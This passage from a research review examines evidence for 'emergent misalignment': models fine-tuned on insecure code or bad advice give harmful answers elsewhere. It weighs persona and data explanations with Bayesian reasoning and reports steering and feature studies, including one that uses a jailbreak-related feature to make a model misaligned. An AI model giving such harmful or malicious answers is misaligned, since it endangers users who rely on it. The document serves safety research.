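| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

The researchers conclude from the averages that fine-tuning is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona, because only the fine-tuned models became less harmful with distance. Among the models told to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, but Olmo's was strongly negative and Gemma's was strongly positive. Olmo's correlation was almost the same whether the researchers fine-tuned it or told it to be evil, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two for that model.

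The column for harmful examples is even harder to use as evidence against personas. The eight example answers responded to open-ended questions like those in the original evaluation, but the researchers measured distance from the code. If a model generalises from examples in its prompt by resemblance, it should give its most harmful answers to prompts that resemble those questions, and many such prompts will be far from the code. The data account would then also predict a positive correlation between distance from the code and harmfulness. A fairer test would measure distance from the eight examples.

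The evidence rules out one version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character who behaves the same way everywhere. Such a model should not become so much less harmful as prompts grow less like its training data, unless those prompts leave less room for harm. But few defenders of the persona explanation would accept that version, because the original insecure-code model gave mostly harmless answers. On Marks and colleagues' account, fine-tuning could instead produce a character who is dangerous mainly in certain situations, or a malicious character whom the model portrays more often on some prompts than on others.

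This reply preserves the persona explanation, but if the persona misbehaves exactly where the distance measure predicts, the explanation adds nothing to that measure. To be useful, the persona explanation has to predict something the distance measure doesn't, such as what kind of harm the model will do.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence of this sort. They generated obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same user requests, so the distances were the same for both sets. Yet models trained on the obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies to other questions, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Models trained on the subtly wrong answers were less likely to recommend anything illegal, and a feature for understatement tended to be active instead. A persona theorist would say that the model had inferred a joker from one set and a plausible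 deceiver from the other. A data theorist can answer that each model carried over the style of its training answers. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model on the obviously wrong answers rewritten in a sober style, then checking whether the jokes disappear while the recklessness remains.

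## Judging whether evidence for one explanation confirms the other

A finding inside a network confirms a behavioural explanation only to the extent that rival explanations make that finding less likely, and the same is true when behavioural evidence is used to confirm a mechanistic explanation. For example, the sarcasm feature that Wang and colleagues found would probably be active whether a model was portraying a joker or had only carried over the style of its training answers, so it does little to help us choose between those two explanations.

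### How much a finding should change a probability

Bigelow and colleagues used Bayes' rule to describe how a model weighs the examples in its prompt. Researchers can use the same rule to weigh evidence about a model. Let H be an explanation, R its only rival and E a finding. Then

p(H | E) = p(H) × p(E | H) / [p(H) × p(E | H) + p(R) × p(E | R)]

Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of 0.5, and the finding is 90% likely if H is true. If it is also 80% likely under R, the probability of H rises to

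0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 0.53

If it is only 20% likely under R, the probability of H rises to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82

H predicts the finding equally well in both cases, so a researcher who checks only whether a result fits the favoured explanation can't tell weak confirmation from strong.

Ten independent findings with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8 would raise the probability of H to about 0.76, less than a single finding with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2 would. Findings about a single network are also rarely independent. If a feature is active on questions about medicine, it will probably be active on questions about health insurance too, so the second measurement adds little. An experiment that could strongly confirm an explanation can also provide strong evidence against it. If a finding with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2 fails to appear, the probability of H falls to 0.11.

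Nobody can calculate p(E | R) exactly for a language model, but a rough estimate is still useful because making one requires working out what the rival explanation predicts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, borrow a stricter standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. In the notation above, this means p(E | R) must be close to zero for every serious rival.

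Evidence for a mechanism isn't automatically evidence for a behavioural explanation that the mechanism would support. Suppose you learn that a card drawn from a standard deck is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13, because learning the colour also rules out the two red aces. Similarly, a finding could make it more likely that the "toxic persona" feature causes harmful answers without making it more likely that the model is portraying a malicious character. To find out whether the finding confirms the persona explanation, we have to compare that explanation with its own rivals.

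### Directions named after the texts they came from

Some findings about directions are certain to appear whichever explanation is true. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) use a version of the persona-vector method to find an "evil" direction. They keep only texts that a second model judged coherent and found to show the intended trait. The direction, v, is the average activation over the evil texts minus the average over the harmless ones.

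The evil texts must then lie further along v on average than the harmless ones. A text's position along v is v·h, where h is its activations. The difference between the two average positions is therefore v·v, a sum of squares, which is positive whatever the texts are about. Comparing recipes with football reports would yield a "recipe" direction with the same property. The finding is certain under every explanation, so it doesn't confirm any of them.

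The procedure doesn't test whether "evil" is the right name for the direction, because cruel texts may also differ from harmless ones in tone or subject. Friedman and Duede raise this problem for directions named "truth". Researchers often find these directions with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict labels such as "true" and "false" from a model's activations. Most true statements in such a dataset are also widely believed by experts, so a successful probe could be tracking either property. One set of probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, which suggests they had not found a general representation of truth.

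A direction provides independent evidence when researchers use it to make a prediction that could have failed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for trait directions in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. They found an "evil" direction after 0.22% of pretraining, and adding it to the finished assistant's activations made its answers to new, neutral questions more evil. This result is less surprising if later training draws on characters the network learned during pretraining, as the persona selection model holds, than if assistant training built the representation of evil from scratch.

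But Moskvoretskii and colleagues use "persona" to mean a disposition, such as being evil or impolite, not a character with many connected traits. A network that had learned only that cruel sentences tend to follow cruel sentences might also form an "evil" direction early. The result is therefore good evidence that the direction forms early, but much weaker evidence that harmful answers come from a character.

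### What successful steering leaves open

*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, uses steering to show that directions in a model's activations affect its output. The paper treats this effect as necessary for concluding that the model uses those directions. But it isn't sufficient, because a direction may affect the output when researchers push the activations hard along it and still play no part when the model runs normally.

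Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first built a case in which they knew how a model would behave if it used a particular value. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One part of the state, either 0 or 1, depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal record of this value but left the written text alone. If the model was using the record, it should have applied the next move to the changed value. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when they edited a random part of the activations. When they also changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit hadn't simply forced a particular answer.

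The researchers then examined function vectors, which are steering vectors made from the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The task was translating English words into Spanish for Llama and putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen. They steered each model on prompts with the example answers shuffled so that they no longer matched the questions. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activations in every layer from the steered one onwards with those from a correct prompt. Steering achieved 82% of the effect of this replacement in Llama and 54% in Qwen.

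However, Llama's vector was 26 times as large as the typical difference between the activations for a shuffled prompt and a correct one, and Qwen's was 77 times as large. Vectors shrunk to the size of that difference produced less than 2% of the yardstick effect. Inserting the correct prompt's own activations at the steered layer alone also had almost no effect.

Suppose H is the claim that the model normally performs the task by moving along this direction at this layer, and R is the claim that a large enough push along it changes the answer. Both predict that the oversized vector will work, so its success hardly favours H. Steering at the natural size can distinguish H from R, and here the result counted against H. In Qwen, an oversized vector made for a different task worked at least as well as the correct one of the same size, so even the direction of the push mattered less than one might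 expect.

Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model, and they chose combinations in which steering worked well. The models may also keep the relevant information at other tokens or spread it over several layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that most steering vectors are unnatural, but it shows that researchers need to report the size of their vectors. Interchange interventions partly avoid the problem of unnatural vectors because they insert values of a natural size.

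Steering may also fail to single out one direction. Suppose later layers respond only to the sum of two activations. Steering with (1, 1) adds 2 to the sum, and so does steering with (2, 0), although the two directions are 45 degrees apart. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small steering strengths. If the later layers ignore even one direction, infinitely many vectors have the same effect on the output as the one the researchers found.

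Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors for traits such as politeness in two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they found one vector by subtracting averages and another by taking the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet answers steered with either vector scored about the same. This comparison is informative only where steering clearly worked, because two vectors that barely affect the answers will also seem equivalent. The proof doesn't have this weakness, and it implies that a vector named "polite" can steer the model successfully even if the model represents politeness along a noticeably different direction.

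### From web pages to harmful answers

In August 2026, Clemens Vetter, David Kaczér and colleagues published *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which tests a three-step explanation. According to this explanation, pretraining text about villains gives a model persona features, fine-tuning on bad examples makes these features more active, and their activity produces harmful answers.

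The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned other copies on good advice about the same subjects. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good advice did so at most 0.5% of the time. The researchers then used Wang and colleagues' method to measure how much more active each sparse-autoencoder feature was after training on bad advice than after training on good advice. Comparing models trained on the same subject excludes changes that any training on that subject would cause.

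Most of the 200 features that increased most in activity had no obvious connection with alignment. But in all four models, some of them concerned jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or role play. Features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

The researchers picked 126 promising features by hand and steered the well-behaved models with them. Only 25 features produced misaligned answers without making too many answers incoherent. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, is active on attempts to turn an assistant into an uncensored or evil character. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice.

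The researchers also tested whether almost any feature that fine-tuning had raised would have a similar effect. They steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the 200 that had risen furthest, and recorded the highest misalignment rate each feature could produce while the answers stayed coherent. The average was between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. Such a difference would be unlikely if most raised features had similar effects, so this is strong evidence that a feature's content matters. The comparison also avoids the circularity of naming a direction after its source texts, because choosing features for their sinister descriptions can't by itself make steering work. However, the researchers report no such baseline for Gemma 3, the model that produced the 62%.

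The researchers also turned features down in the misaligned models. In Gemma 2 9B, turning down a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers from 17–28%, depending on the subject, to less than 1%. This is better evidence that the fine-tuned model relies on the feature than upward steering is, because the model was giving harmful answers before the researchers intervened.

The features that caused the most misalignment when turned up did not always reduce it the most when turned down. Turning up one Gemma 2 feature, for moralising about gender roles, could make 35% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, but turning it down in the model trained on bad legal advice reduced the rate only from 17% to 15%. Turning up a Gemma 3 feature for stories about AI and space colonies could make only 4% of answers misaligned, so researchers who only turned features up would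 have missed it. Yet turning it down in the model trained on bad medical advice reduced the rate from 35% to 4%.

Suppressing a behaviour by steering a feature doesn't prove that the feature caused it. Turning up a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty also removed most of Gemma 2's medical misalignment. How much fine-tuning had raised a feature did not predict the effect of steering it.

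The researchers ran one million web documents through the models to find out what kind of text the features came from. They used a public pretraining dataset because the developers of the four models have not published their own. For each of 23 features that had produced misalignment, they ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated the feature. The highest-ranked pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Because the ranking measures only which texts activate the features now, it does not show which texts created them.

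The researchers then fine-tuned models on the highest-ranked documents. Training on the raw pages made the target feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. For three features, they also selected 1,000 pages, tidied them and paired each with a suitable question, keeping the human author's content and tone. Models trained on these pairs seldom became misaligned, and many of their answers made no sense. In the strongest result, 4.6% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent.

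The researchers had more success when a language model used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Trained on these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Pairs based on one Gemma model's feature also worked on the other Gemma model. When the synthetic pairs came from random web pages instead, Gemma 3's rate was 4.0%, so the content of the original pages contributed to the effect. Statistical support for this is modest because each rate comes from a single training run and eight test questions.

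The study supports some parts of the explanation much better than others:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice raises persona features | Supported in four models, though most of the features that rose were unrelated to alignment |
| Raising such a feature can make a model misaligned | Supported for 25 of 126 features |
| The fine-tuned model relies on such a feature | Supported for some features and subjects |
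| Text about villains and domination activates the features | Supported |
| Fine-tuning on human-written text of this kind makes a model misaligned | Not supported |
| Such text created the features during pretraining | Untested |

The failure with human-written pages is strong evidence against the view that exposure to villainous content is enough, but weak evidence about whether such pages created the features during pretraining. Random web pages also made the models incoherent, so training a chatbot to answer with web text probably makes it incoherent regardless of where its features came from. A more direct test would add or remove the villainous documents during pretraining, which the researchers could not afford.

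Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role, and that synthetic answers do this efficiently. This fits the persona selection model, but the result also fits Li and colleagues' explanation based on resemblance, because a chatbot's answer resembles the test conversations more than a blog post does. Neither explanation clearly made the result more likely than the other did, so the result shouldn't change anyone's preference between them. Training on answers that people wrote to the same questions would at least show whether the format or the AI-generated wording matters.

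### Using a direction to find harmful training data

Vetter and colleagues used features to search for text that might have created them. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used directions to find the fine-tuning examples responsible for a trait, then retrained the model to check the results.

Their method extends influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Let t be the list of numbers describing how the model's loss on the example changes with each parameter. Let g be the corresponding list for whatever the researchers want to explain. The influence of the example is

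−g · C⁻¹t

where C describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. Usually g is based on the probability of one particular answer, so the method tends to pick out training examples that share that answer's words. Kowal and colleagues instead based g on activity along a direction such as "evil".

In one test, a fine-tuned model advised a user on violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. With the "evil" direction, the method found examples about slavery, crime and conspiracy theories.

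Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster methods. One measures how much further the training answer lies along the direction than the answer the model would have given anyway. The other uses only the position of the training answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 seconds with the first shortcut and 57 seconds with the second.

To test the rankings, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining made the models considerably less evil, and the full method worked better than ordinary influence functions. The shortcuts did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but on the mathematical mistakes, the one that needed the least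 compute sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

They then used real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset to train Qwen2 7B to follow instructions. Training on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data ranked safest by the method that used the least compute gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

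Here an internal measurement correctly predicted the effect of changing the data, which is the test a training-data explanation needs. If the direction were unrelated to how the examples made the model evil, choosing examples by it should have worked no better than choosing them at random. The experiments therefore confirm that the ranking identifies harmful data.

These results do much less to confirm that training made the models evil by strengthening that direction. A classifier that flagged nasty examples from their text alone might have produced a similar ranking, and removing those examples would have helped whatever happened inside the network. To test this, researchers could train a model on the highest-ranked examples while preventing it from moving along the direction. If the model became just as evil, the direction would still be useful for identifying such examples, but strengthening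 it would not be how they made the model evil.

### Why internal findings need behavioural tests

Kowal and colleagues had to retrain models and read the models' answers to check whether the internal ranking was right. Friedman and Duede argue that internal findings generally need this kind of behavioural support, and that behaviour in one setting isn't enough. Their main targets are studies that look inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions.

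One example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. Suppose a probe finds an internal state that matches true statements, occurs across many subjects and influences the model's answers. That result is nearly as likely if the state is an acceptance as it is if the state is a belief. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

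Friedman and Duede compare this with research on electric fish, which they take from a 2017 article by John Krakauer and colleagues. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied their nervous systems by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey affect a small part of the field, while the wider signals mostly come from other fish. When they applied small, local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they had missed in their earlier experiments.

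The argument is convincing for a broad claim such as "the model believes this", because a belief should affect behaviour in many settings. It is less convincing for narrow claims. Nanda and colleagues, for example, didn't need to observe their network in varied surroundings to show that it added numbers by rotation. But they still relied partly on behaviour, because they deleted parts of the network and measured how its answers changed. Friedman and Duede also accept that if behaviour depends so much on context, a result from one kind of conversation may not hold in another.

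### Why behaviour alone may not separate mechanisms

Multiple realisation is an equally serious problem for researchers who study behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that you can't tell from a good test score which mechanism produced it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that similar behaviour can make a model seem more like a human mind than it is.

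The general argument follows from the rule for confirmation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers hypotheses about a model that give the same probability to every result a set of tests could produce. For such hypotheses, p(E | H) always equals p(E | R), so repeating the tests any number of times would not change their probabilities. This limit applies to a fixed set of tests. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions for all of them may make different predictions for a new one, which is a reason to try more settings, as Friedman and Duede recommend.

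Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) show in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* how much a further behavioural test can add. In a benchmark of 140,000 trials, they asked 12 language models to choose between cheaper and better versions of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. All 12 models chose the better product more often when it was a treat, as people do. From this result alone, a reader might have concluded that the models decide as people do.

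The researchers were testing the theory that people care more about quality and less about price when they think of a purchase as a treat. They therefore varied price and quality separately in tests of the ten models whose answer probabilities they could measure. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. The models' choices had shifted in the human direction, but mostly not in the way the theory predicts.

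Sun and colleagues conclude that different behaviour implies different mechanisms, but that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared one. They think researchers will probably need probes, steering or other interventions to identify the mechanism. The first inference can fail, because the same mechanism can produce different behaviour under different settings, as two identical thermostats do when set to different temperatures. Their comparison with humans is also indirect, because the human pattern came from a theory and earlier studies rather than from people answering the same questions.

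Researchers may need both behavioural and mechanistic evidence to distinguish what a model believes from what it accepts for practical purposes. They could raise the stakes of a question without changing the evidence given to the model, then record its answer and the position of its internal activations along a "truth" direction. If the answer changed but the position did not, the model would seem to have a stable, belief-like state that practical considerations had overridden. The answers alone would not reveal that state, and a probe used in only one setting could not show that it was stable.
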